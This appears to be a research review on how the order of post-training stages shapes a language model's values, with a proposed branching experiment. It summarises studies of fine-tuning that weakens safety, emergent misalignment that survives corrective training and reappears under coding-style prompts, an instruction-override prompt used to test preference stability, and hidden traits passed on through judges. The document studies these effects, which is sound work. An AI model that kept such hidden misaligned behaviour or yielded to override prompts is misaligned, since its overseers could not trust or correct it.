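In the main comparison, the last stage used slanted data and every earlier stage used an even mixture. The exaggeration averaged 4.4 points for SFT-DPO-GRPO and 12.9 points for SFT-GRPO-DPO across the three models and three pairs of groups (by party, education and religion).

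Swapping the methods doesn't isolate the effect of order, because it also changed which one learned from the slanted data. Comparing SFT-GRPO with SFT-DPO-GRPO is cleaner, since both end with GRPO on the same slanted data. The average exaggeration was 8.9 points without the DPO stage and 4.4 points with it. Most of the models had little preference for either group when GRPO began, so forgetting alone can't explain the gap. A balanced round of DPO apparently made the same GRPO training less effective. That resembles gating, although it involves two methods and a single set of opinions.

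Liu and colleagues suggest a mechanism. In this study, the model answered each question eight times during GRPO, and answers that matched the target scored higher. If all eight answers are the same, they get the same score, so there are no score differences for GRPO to use in training.

DPO makes this more likely because it concentrates a model's answers more heavily on one option. On a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (one option certain), models trained on balanced data averaged below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. For a question with two options, that is roughly the difference between choosing the more likely one 80% and 95% of the time. Eight answers would all agree about 17% of the time in the first case (0.8⁸) and 66% in the second (0.95⁸).

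The mechanism is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. Adding the DPO stage reduced the exaggeration for all three pairs of groups in Llama and OLMo, but increased it for all three in Qwen. The SFT-DPO-GRPO models also received one more round of balanced training, and no comparison model received an equal amount of unrelated training.

A value should also show in answers to questions the model has not trained on. On such questions, the models' answers moved toward the slant of the training data but usually fell short of it. The two three-stage paths differed by only about 1.4 points on average, so the order of DPO and GRPO mostly affected answers to reworded training questions.

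### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove existing preferences. They used SFT to make eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each one further on every mixture of answers. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data erased the preference, however strong it was. Balanced DPO left it almost unchanged, and with DPO, models with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement.

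The two methods' loss functions account for much of this. Take one question with a Democratic and a Republican answer, and let p be the share of training examples that favour the Democratic one. SFT fits the examples best when the model gives the Democratic answer with probability p, wherever it started. DPO measures change from a frozen copy of the starting model, and it fits the examples best when

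final log-odds = starting log-odds + (1/β)·log(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds compare the Democratic answer with the Republican one, and Liu and colleagues fixed the setting β at 0.1. With balanced data, p is one half and the last term is zero, so DPO's best solution is to leave the preference unchanged. Cancelling a stronger starting preference takes more opposing answers, which matches the experiment's results. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times that of the DPO runs, which would have helped them overwrite earlier training.

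DPO therefore tends to keep an earlier preference largely because of how the method works. This tendency is carry-over rather than gating, because the formula adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. This could also explain why DPO in *Value Drifts* moved a model only part of the way towards a stance that SFT had made unlikely.

The three-stage paths kept more of the original preference, and SFT-DPO-GRPO kept the most in Llama. On that path, four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models never reached equal agreement, whatever the final mixture. With DPO last, three Llama models, seven Qwen models and no OLMo models failed to reach it, so the better order for removing a preference depended on the model. On the three-stage paths, the models had also learned the original preference over two stages before any attempt to undo it, which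 could make it harder to remove in any order.

Models that ended with similar preferences could still differ in how easily those preferences changed. The table covers Llama models that went through three stages and ended up agreeing mostly with Democrats. It shows how many of their Democratic answers became Republican after a prompt told them to ignore their instructions and choose the Republican answer, and how many did after further fine-tuning on Republican answers.

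| Preference after the first stage | Switched after the prompt | Switched after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The models that had started out Republican resisted the prompt but quickly returned to Republican answers under fine-tuning. This looks like the fast relearning that Huang and colleagues found after reversing a model's safety training. Incomplete forgetting can explain the quick return, which concerns one preference learned twice. The return may also be partly an artefact of the grouping, because every model above 60% agreement counted as Democratic, and models that had switched sides may have ended up nearer 60% than those that had been Democratic all along. After only two stages, the gap under fine-tuning was much smaller, at 37% compared with 26%.

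### Harmlessness and helpfulness

Reversing the order of harmlessness and helpfulness training comes closer to a test of cascades, because the order of the content changes while the method stays the same. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on each objective alone and on both in sequence. They measured harmlessness as the share of responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged safe, and helpfulness as a win rate, on which the starting model scores 50%.

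| DPO training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 66.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |

Each objective did better when it came last, which is consistent with a recency effect. It is less clear whether order changed the overall result, because the paper gives two different averages of the two scores with harmlessness first, 69.4% in one place and 64.4% in another. The average with harmlessness last is 68.7%.

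The single-objective runs allow a rough check for gating. Harmlessness training raised harmlessness by 43.7 points in the starting model but by only 36.6 points after helpfulness training, even though the model then had more room to improve. Helpfulness training raised helpfulness by 27.2 points in the starting model and by 36.4 points after harmlessness training. Converting the scores to log-odds shrinks the difference for helpfulness, but both differences remain.

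Forgetting the earlier objective would not by itself make the later one easier or harder to learn, so these differences could be due to gating. However, the comparison has no neutral first stage, and the paper does not indicate how much the figures would vary between runs.

*OrthAlign* proposes reducing such conflicts by restricting the later stage's weight changes to directions that matter little for the earlier objective. This raised the average score to 79.6% with harmlessness first and 77.3% with harmlessness last. The recency effect remained, as each objective still scored higher when it was trained last (92.7% compared with 88.1% for harmlessness, and 71.1% compared with 61.9% for helpfulness).

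### Four pairs of objectives under DPO

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used DPO to train the released 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on four pairs of objectives, with each pair trained in both orders. Their main measure, the margin, is how much more strongly a model favours the better of two fixed answers than the original assistant did, so zero means no change.

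Their results allow the same check for gating. For each objective, the table compares the gain in margin when it came first with the gain when it came second, after the other objective in its pair:

| Dataset | Objective | Gain when first | Gain when second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.925 | 0.971 | +5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.731 | 0.791 | +8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.048 | 4.143 | +2% |
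| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.925 | 1.028 | +11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.071 | 11.866 | −16% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.814 | +31% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.195 | 9.593 | +17% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 5.331 | 6.101 | +14% |

In HH-RLHF, harmlessness and helpfulness training each added almost the same amount whether it came first or second, so there is little sign of gating. Most of the interaction was spillover. Helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.362 before harmlessness training began, so harmlessness training started from a lower level.

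The larger changes in PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to interpret. The harmlessness margin grew less after helpfulness training, but the share of answer pairs on which the model improved on the original assistant was about 95% in either order. The helpfulness margin grew more after harmlessness training, but the corresponding share rose more when helpfulness came first (17 points, compared with 7).

In UltraFeedback, honesty and instruction following each gained more when trained second. A shared trait explains this better than one value helping with the other, since training on instruction following alone raised the honesty margin by 7.5, more than honesty training itself did. Both sets of examples probably teach the model to prefer generally better answers.

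Seven of the eight gains were larger when the stage came second, possibly for a technical reason. The researchers froze the original model and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Adapters of this type normally start with no effect on the output, so learning can be slow at first. A second stage starts with an adapter that the first stage has already trained, which could speed up learning regardless of what the first stage taught. Measuring how much of the increase comes from this would require a test with a neutral first stage.

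Forgetting explains only some of the final scores. It fits coherence, which ended at 0.720 when trained first and 1.023 when trained last. But harmlessness ended higher when trained first in both datasets that included it (0.707 versus 0.609 in HH-RLHF, and 16.930 versus 13.184 in PKU-SafeRLHF), the reverse of what forgetting would produce. Bhandari and colleagues used one random seed, so the smaller of these gaps could easily be due to chance.

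They also checked whether the later objective pushed the weights directly against the earlier one. It didn't, as the two gradients were almost perpendicular in every run. Order could still have an effect, because by the formula given earlier that effect depends on the curvature of the losses as well as their gradients. A more basic limitation is that the models never wrote answers in these tests. The margins show which of two given answers a model assigns a higher probability, and its behaviour in conversation could differ.

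### Safety before or after other tasks

Companies often fine-tune released assistants, and this can weaken their safety even when the data are harmless. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung and colleagues fine-tuned models on a safety task and a capability task in both orders. Safety deteriorated more when the capability task came last, but ordinary forgetting is enough to explain this.

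Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended this work to all six orders of three tasks: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They started from the released Mistral and Llama assistants and measured how often each model complied with 240 harmful requests. The original Llama model complied with 5.8% of them. The table shows its compliance after each task:

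| Order of tasks | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

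Every order made the model less safe, and the two that ended with science training reduced safety the most. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report that compliance after science training was 10.4% when that stage came first and averaged 47.7% when it came last. They conclude that the effect of science training depends on what preceded it.

However, most of that 47.7% was there before the science training began. The science training added 4.6 points when it came first, and 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last. Even this difference could be an effect of measuring in percentage points. In log-odds, the increase was 0.63 when science came first, and 0.56 or 0.91 when it came last, so there is no clear sign of gating.

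Code training seems a better candidate, since it raised compliance by 24.6 points when it came first but lowered it by 14.2 points after summaries and science, and a change of scale can't explain that reversal. A recency effect can explain it, though, because code training seems to pull the model towards a certain level of compliance whatever its starting level. Compliance was always between 19.6% and 30.4% just after code training, even though it had ranged from 5.8% to 38.8% before.

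The effect of order nearly disappeared when the researchers mixed 500 safety examples into each task and also trained the model to match the original assistant's predictions on them. Llama's final compliance then ranged from 0.8% to 2.1% across the six orders, compared with 19.6% to 52.1% without this addition. Mistral's results also became much more similar across orders, but it refused 61.5% of a set of harmless requests that look risky, up from 13.0%.

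These experiments reordered tasks and tracked safety. They show that order can greatly affect how much of an existing disposition survives, but they didn't train a second value, so they couldn't test whether order changes how a model learns later values.

### Earlier training that a standard test misses

Corrective training can hide an earlier disposition without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, the models could behave well on the usual test questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the coding data, for example through an instruction to answer with a Python string.

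Partial forgetting could explain this. The corrective training may have overwritten the bad behaviour in ordinary conversation but left it intact in coding contexts. The researchers didn't run the two stages in reverse, so the result is evidence that effects of the first stage persisted, but not that the order mattered. It suggests that an order experiment should test both models in contexts that resemble each stage of their training.

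### Equal accuracy, different gains from the same training

The clearest sign of gating in post-training comes from a study of reasoning, *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in one of two ways before giving them the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Some copies learned by SFT to imitate correct solutions from a larger teacher model. Others learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher's predictions provide feedback on every token.

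The two groups began reinforcement learning with similar accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, with the SFT copies slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the distilled copies scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT copies between 33.4% and 36.8%. The SFT copies had stopped improving by about step 100, while the distilled ones were still getting better.

The same training produced a larger gain in one group than in the other, as the definition of gating requires. Forgetting alone can't easily explain this. If reinforcement learning had overwritten the earlier training, the two groups should have become more alike, but they moved apart. A head start can't explain it either, at least not one the benchmarks could detect.

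Acikgoz and colleagues think the distilled copies may have done better because distillation trains a model on its own solutions, which are also what reinforcement learning works with. Overall variety in the copies' answers, which would give reinforcement learning more to choose from, doesn't explain the difference. The researchers measured entropy, or how unpredictable a model's next token is, and found that some SFT copies started with higher entropy than some distilled ones but still performed worse after reinforcement learning.

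Another of their experiments probably isn't an example of gating, though it resembles one. A student that had already improved through reinforcement learning scored 38.5% before distillation and 28.4% after it, although the same teacher usually helps weaker students. An untrained student distilled from the same teacher finished at 29.2%. The similar final scores suggest that distillation overwrote most of what the stronger student had learned.

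In the equal-accuracy comparison, only the training method of the earlier stage varied. Both groups were learning to solve problems rather than learning a value. The distilled copies may also have started with skills that the benchmarks missed. Reinforcement learning would then have brought out an advantage they already had, instead of teaching them more.

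## A checkpoint design that separates gating from a shared trait

The equal-accuracy experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues is nearly the right design for testing gating, but a version for values would vary what the earlier stage taught instead of the training method. It would also need to separate the effect of one disposition from the effect of a shared trait. Researchers could build this experiment from existing methods, but nobody appears to have run all of it.

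Masten and Cicchetti wanted experiments with random assignment, and these are much easier with models than with children. Researchers can make as many copies of a model as they like and randomly assign them to different training. Unlike even twins, the copies are identical at the start.

### The branches

Let A be honesty and B acceptance of correction, as before. The design needs two more dispositions. C has no obvious link to B (concern for animals, say), and D is one that nobody trains, such as patience with rude users. Every branched run starts from the same checkpoint and has two stages of equal length:

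| Branch | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A then B | The sequence of interest |
| B then A | The same data in the opposite order |
| Neutral then B | What B-training achieves after an equal amount of other training |
| A then neutral | Whether the effects of A-training last without B-training |
| Neutral only | How far scores drift under any training |
| A and B mixed in both stages | The same data in no particular order |
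| C then B | Whether other value training works as well as A |

The main comparison is between a branch trained on A then B and a branch given neutral training then B. B comes second in both, so a recency effect can't explain why one branch gains more from it than the other. Recency matters only when comparing branches that end on different training, such as A then B and B then A.

Each stage should have the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. If a single schedule declined across both stages, the disposition trained second would get weaker training. Researchers should also clear the optimizer's running averages between stages. Sweeney's work on AdamW implies that the optimizer would otherwise keep applying part of the A-training during B-training.

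Data that look neutral can still pass on a model's leanings. In their experiments with survey opinions, Liu and colleagues took pairs of models that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems. They then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models differed in the same direction as their teachers in every combination tested, although the data contained no opinion questions. The same model should therefore write the neutral examples for every branch, so that any leaning it passes on is common to all of them. Using several neutral datasets, as Hunter and colleagues did, would show how much the choice of neutral text matters.

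Even then, neutral training may be too weak a control. Hunter and colleagues found that the shifts after neutral training predicted the spillover from SFT less well than drift did (correlations of 0.34 and 0.58, respectively). Training on almost any trait seems to have some effects that neutral training lacks, and the C-then-B branch is included to detect them.

After the second stage, all the branches go through the same neutral phase, which should shrink any gap due to recency but may not close it. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people in turn, then on all six mixed together for 30 more passes. Before the mixed training, a simple classifier using the model's activations could distinguish people in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy was about 63%, compared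 with 50% for guessing, and most of the decline came in the first few passes. A trace in the activations need not affect behaviour, but the result suggests continuing the neutral phase until the gap stops shrinking, rather than waiting for it to reach zero.

### A worked example

Suppose the score for B is the share of conversations in which a model gives way when a user rightly corrects it. These results are made up:

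| Branch | Before B-training | After B-training | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral then B | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.81 |
| A then B | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.39 |

The A-trained copy starts 10 points ahead and finishes 20 points ahead. The 10-point head start is carry-over. The other 10 points look like gating, but percentage points can mislead here, as they can for learning speed. In log-odds, the two gains are

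log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.4/0.6) = 0.81

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.5/0.5) = 1.39

The A-trained copy still gains 0.58 more in log-odds, but many apparent cases of gating would disappear after this conversion. For example, if the neutral copy had gone from 10% to 20% and the A-trained copy from 30% to 49%, the gains would have been 10 and 19 points, but both would equal 0.81 in log-odds.

Some evidence suggests that a scale of this kind suits dispositions. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. They converted each rate to the probit scale, which gives its position on a normal curve and is similar in shape to log-odds. For each pair of topics, the rates on the trained and untrained topics then fell close to a single straight line across models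 and training settings. In probits, the gains in the worked example would be 0.51 and 0.84, so the conclusion would be the same.

Both scales give infinite values at 0% and 100%. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by recording k cases in n answers as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). The result is finite but imprecise. With 100 answers, going from no cases to one raises the log-odds by 1.1, more than the neutral copy's whole gain in the example. It is better to choose dispositions that start well away from both ends.

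Changing the scale can't settle the matter by itself, however. If a scale treated the steps from 40% to 50%, from 50% to 60% and from 60% to 80% as equal, both copies would gain two steps. The design therefore needs an eighth branch, a matched start, which reaches 50% on B without A-training and then gets the same B-training as the others.

If this copy finishes at about 69%, it has gained 0.81 in log-odds, the same as the neutral copy, so A-training explains why the A-trained copy reached 80%. If it also finishes at 80%, the starting level explains the extra gain. When two copies start at the same score and finish at different ones, no change of scale can remove the difference.

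The simplest way to create the matched start is to add a few B examples at the end of the neutral stage. But that copy will already have learned the easiest part of B, so it may gain less from the rest. Another way is to train many neutral copies and pick those that score 50%. Some will have scored well by luck, so researchers should pick them with one set of questions and measure their starting level with another. Neither method is perfect, so it would be sensible to use both.

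### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results expected under each explanation alone. An "ordinary gain" is the increase in log-odds from B-training in the neutral-then-B branch.

| Branch or measure | Carry-over | Recency | Gating | Shared trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral then B | Ordinary gain in B | Ordinary gain in B | Ordinary gain in B | Ordinary gain in B |
| A then B | Head start in B, ordinary gain | Ordinary gain in B, A fades | Larger or smaller gain in B | Head start in B, ordinary gain |
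| B then A | B ends as in A then B | B fades, A is strong | Ordinary gain in B, so B ends at a different level from A then B | B ends as in A then B |
| A then neutral | B stays higher | A fades | A stays higher, B hardly changes | A, B and D stay higher |
| Neutral only | Drift only | Drift only | Drift only | Drift only |
| A and B mixed | B ends as in A then B | A and B end between the two orders | B probably ends between the two orders | B ends as in A then B |
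| C then B | Ordinary gain in B | Ordinary gain in B, C fades | Ordinary gain in B | Head start in B, ordinary gain |
| Matched start, then B | Ordinary gain in B | Ordinary gain in B | Ordinary gain in B, unlike A then B | Ordinary gain in B |
| D, in any branch | Drift only | Drift only | Drift only | Rises after A, B or C |
| Final neutral phase | B keeps its lead | Gap between the two orders shrinks | Difference in B lasts if there is a cascade | A, B and D stay higher together |

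The predictions from carry-over and a shared trait match in most rows. They differ on D and on whether C-training gives B a head start, as A-training does. The scores at the end of the first stage can also be used to run the product test for a single trait, based on the spillover from A and C onto B and D.

Gating changes how much a copy gains from B-training, while a shared trait that simply raises every score does not. An unusual gain would therefore count against that kind of shared trait, but it might not rule out one that works in another way.

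### When the shared trait speeds up learning

Honesty training might make a model more conscientious in general, and a conscientious model might need fewer examples to learn when to give way. Both accounts would then be partly right. B-training would achieve more after A-training than after neutral training, which is gating by the earlier definition. But the extra gain would come from the shared trait, and honesty training would be only one of several ways to strengthen it.

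If honesty itself makes correction easier to learn, a developer has to teach honesty first. If the shared trait is what makes it easier, teaching concern for animals first might work just as well.

The C-then-B branch can show how much of the extra gain depends on the trait. Suppose D is a rough measure of the trait, and that A-training raises D by 0.4 in log-odds while C-training raises it by 0.2. The extra gain in B after A-training was 0.58. If the trait accounts for all of that gain, and its effect is proportional to D, the extra gain after C-training should be half as large, or 0.29. If only honesty matters, it should be zero.

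A result of 0.15 would suggest a mixture. C-training would have produced an extra gain of 0.15 from a rise of 0.2 in the trait, so the rise of 0.4 from A-training should produce 0.30. The remaining 0.28 would be specific to honesty.

This calculation assumes that D reflects the trait equally well after both kinds of training, and that concern for animals does not directly affect learning B. Neither assumption is safe with only one C and one D. With five or six of each, researchers could plot the extra gain in B against the average rise in the untrained dispositions. If training affects B only through the trait, the point for honesty should lie on the same line as the others.

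The amount of training can also look like gating. *Character training* usually means training a model on descriptions and examples of the character it should have. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model needed more than about 2 million tokens of this training before it improved at all. Suppose B has a similar threshold, A examples count towards it as much as B examples do, and each stage has 1.5 million tokens. The neutral-then-B copy never reaches the threshold, while the A-then-B copy passes it a third of the way through B-training.

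Converting to log-odds would not remove this difference. Doubling the B-training would reveal the reason, because both copies would then improve, but the A-trained copy would start improving 1.5 million tokens sooner. Researchers should therefore test at least two or three amounts of training.

### Weakening the trait's direction

A more direct test is to weaken the shared trait inside the model and see whether the extra gain disappears. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did something similar with emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. Nadaf ran identical answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking.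 These differences gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects.

For a single direction v of length 1, removing it from an activation h means

h → h − (v·h)v

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the formula for removing several directions at once as h → h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors.

Nadaf removed the directions throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, and the share of misaligned answers on unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Editing the weights after fine-tuning left the misalignment in place, so in a test of gating, researchers should start removing the direction just before B-training and continue until it ends.

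They would do this in both the neutral copy and the A-trained copy, and remove a random direction from another pair for comparison. The table gives made-up gains in B, in log-odds, for three possible results:

| Direction removed during B-training | Neutral then B | A then B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 1.39 | The extra gain is still there |
| Shared trait, result 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | The extra gain depended on the trait |
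| Shared trait, result 2 | 0.78 | 1.35 | The extra gain did not depend on the trait |
| Shared trait, result 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | The model could hardly learn B at all |

The third result would be useless, and it is a real risk. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Similarly, if the model needed the direction to learn B, removing it would eliminate the extra gain regardless of what A-training had done.

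Removing a direction can also damage other abilities. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the circuits behind harmful responses partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. Interventions on a few parts of the network usually harmed general ability less than broader ones did. Any such test should measure general ability alongside B.

Researchers can also remove the wrong direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), removing a model's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing an independently built direction did not reduce them, and removing it at every layer made the model incoherent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of an Olmo model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Using the first copy's direction on the second made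 the second more misaligned.

A direction from the shared checkpoint may therefore no longer fit after A-training. Before relying on it, researchers should check in each copy that strengthening it raises A, B and D, and that strengthening a random direction does not.

A gentler version would remove only what A-training added. If A-training moved the average activation by an amount d along v, subtracting d·v from every activation would return the A-trained copy to the neutral copy's average level on the trait and leave the rest of each activation unchanged. Another option is to keep the trait from rising during training. *Inoculation Adapters* describes preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. This reduces the pressure on the weights to move in that direction. Using it during A-training might produce a copy that is more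 honest without much more of the shared trait.

Training only part of the network might have a similar effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread less from one topic to another when they trained only the last three layers. On the probit scale, each unit of unsafe medical advice was associated with 0.37 units of unsafe advice on home repairs, compared with 0.63 when they trained the first three layers. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. Mukherjee and colleagues measured spread between topics, not between dispositions, so before using this method, researchers would have to check that it reduces the rise in D.

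### Keeping the tests for A and B apart

If the questions about correction also reward honesty, A-training will raise the B score without changing the disposition it is meant to measure. Hunter and colleagues found questions with this kind of overlap by scoring every model answer to their question sets on all the other traits, and the same check would work for A, B, C and D.

A-training, B-training and the final tests should also use different judges. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass to a model through a judge's scores. In some of its experiments, the judge was a copy of the model in training, prompted to love being, for example, rude or polite. If one judge supplies the rewards for both A- and B-training, its own leanings could create a link between the two. Using that judge for the final tests would make the problem worse.

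Rescoring answers with a second judge from another developer can show how much the scores depend on the choice of judge. When Hunter and colleagues did this for 1,200 answers, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.92 overall but at only 0.69 for the trait they agreed on least. Measuring an effect on a trait like that would also require human raters.

### Whether a test means the same throughout training

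What a test measures can also change as a model learns. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, the share of texts that expressed a trait on request generally rose during pretraining, but it did not track how strongly a persona vector could steer the model. A low score at an early checkpoint may therefore reflect the model's writing ability more than its disposition.

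As a safeguard, researchers can ask each checkpoint to play one character who accepts correction and another who refuses it. If the two characters get similar scores on the test, its scores at that checkpoint mean little. Researchers can also check whether the same questions are the hardest at early and late checkpoints. If the order of difficulty changes a lot, the test is probably measuring different things at different checkpoints.

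The main comparison is less vulnerable to this, because both copies take the same test at the same stage. It would still be misleading if A-training taught the model the test's format and neutral training did not. The neutral examples should therefore be conversations of about the same length and style as the A examples.

### How many runs

Let g be the gating effect that researchers hope to detect and s the standard deviation of the gain in B between runs of the same branch, both in log-odds. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each branch needs about

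15.7·(s/g)² runs

If s is 0.5, detecting the effect of 0.58 in the worked example takes 12 runs per branch. Separating the two accounts may take many more. If C-training produces half of A-training's extra gain, the difference between them is only 0.29, and detecting it takes 47 runs per branch.

Asking more questions helps much less than adding runs. With 1,000 independent answers and a score near 50%, the sampling error in a gain is only about 0.09, compared with a standard deviation of 0.5. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so Nadaf counts prompts instead of answers. A thousand prompts with one answer each are better than 50 prompts with 20 answers each.

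Each new set of runs should use a different shuffle and, if possible, a different sample of examples, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd ones. Within a set, the neutral-then-B, A-then-B and C-then-B copies should get identical B examples in the same order, so that some of the noise from shuffling cancels out. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* used 40 such pairs of seeds per condition in one experiment.

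Eight branches with 12 runs each make 96 runs, which is a lot, but Liu and colleagues crossed eleven starting models with eleven final mixtures on five training paths, for 605 combinations with one base model and one pair of groups. A smaller plan would start with three branches (neutral then B, A then B, and C then B) and add the others only if these three differ.

### When to test and when to fork

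Researchers can save many checkpoints of a model and decide later which to compare, whereas studies of children have to set the interval between waves of measurement in advance. Since fine-tuning can settle a model's stance within the first tenth of training, the checkpoints should be densest at the start of each stage. Saving after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on would give 12 checkpoints in the first 2,048 steps.

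The effect of A on B might also depend on when A-training happens. To look for such a sensitive period, researchers could start the branches at several points, such as 20% of the way through pretraining, 60%, and the end. The amount of training should be the same for every starting point, unlike in the experiment by Sam and colleagues. Each starting point also needs its own neutral branch, because a model's learning speed differs between them.

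Moving A earlier also lengthens the time between A and B, during which the effects of A-training can fade. Researchers should therefore run two series, one in which A moves and B stays fixed, with neutral training in between, and another in which A and B move together. If only the first series shows an effect of timing, fading is the likely reason. A sensitive period would produce a larger gating effect at one starting point than at those before and after it, in both series.

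Three points may be too few to find a narrow peak. Acikgoz and colleagues started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints of the same distillation run, and the checkpoint at step 50 led to the best final accuracy, ahead of later checkpoints that had already got worse.

### What a random-intercept model would add

Comparing the branches shows the average effect of A-training but ignores differences between runs of the same branch. To use those differences, researchers could subtract the branch's average score at each checkpoint and then fit a random-intercept model across seeds. The model could show whether a run that scores higher than usual on honesty at one checkpoint later gains more in acceptance of correction, and whether acceptance of correction also influences later honesty.

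The effect's strength can also differ between intervals. Usami notes that researchers may let the coefficients vary over time, which suits training because learning rates and data change. Estimating them separately for each interval could narrow down when honesty has an effect.

The statistical model can't replace the branches, because it still couldn't separate fast learning from influence, and runs as alike as those of Michaelov and colleagues would provide little variation to analyze. Its best use might be as a check on the method itself. Researchers would know the true average effect from the randomly assigned branches, so they could test whether the model recovers it, much as Bailey and colleagues did for early mathematics. If it does, its results on series of checkpoints without random assignment would be easier to believe.

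### Which checkpoints to use

Several public collections could supply the starting points:

| Models | Size | What they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion parameters | Checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining and post-training |
| Apertus | 8 billion | A similar series with different data, for replication |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | 1.7 and 3 billion | Versions with and without early value training |
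| Pythia, with the PolyPythia seeds | 14 to 410 million | Nine extra pretraining seeds per size |
| Parc | 130 to 169 million | Six seeds for each of three architectures, 73 checkpoints per run |

Olmo 3 is probably the best choice for the main experiment because it can hold a conversation and its whole training process is public, but it may not be typical. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe advice about extreme sports, the behaviour spread much less to medical questions in Olmo 3 (slope 0.16) than in the other four models (0.39 to 0.66). A positive result would need a repeat in Apertus or another model family.

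The Pythia and Parc models have separate pretraining seeds, which the larger models lack, but they are too small for most tests of values. The effects may also be weaker in small models, since the benefit of an early start grew with scale in the experiments by Minder and colleagues. Finding no gating at 400 million parameters would therefore be weak evidence about an assistant with 100 times as many.

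The models that Minder and colleagues released would allow a quick first test. Researchers could teach the early and ordinary versions the same disposition, one that the constitution doesn't mention. If the early version learned it faster over the same range of scores, that would suggest that early values affect how a model learns other dispositions. Each version comes from only one pretraining run, so chance could still explain the difference, but the result would help researchers decide whether the full design is worth running.
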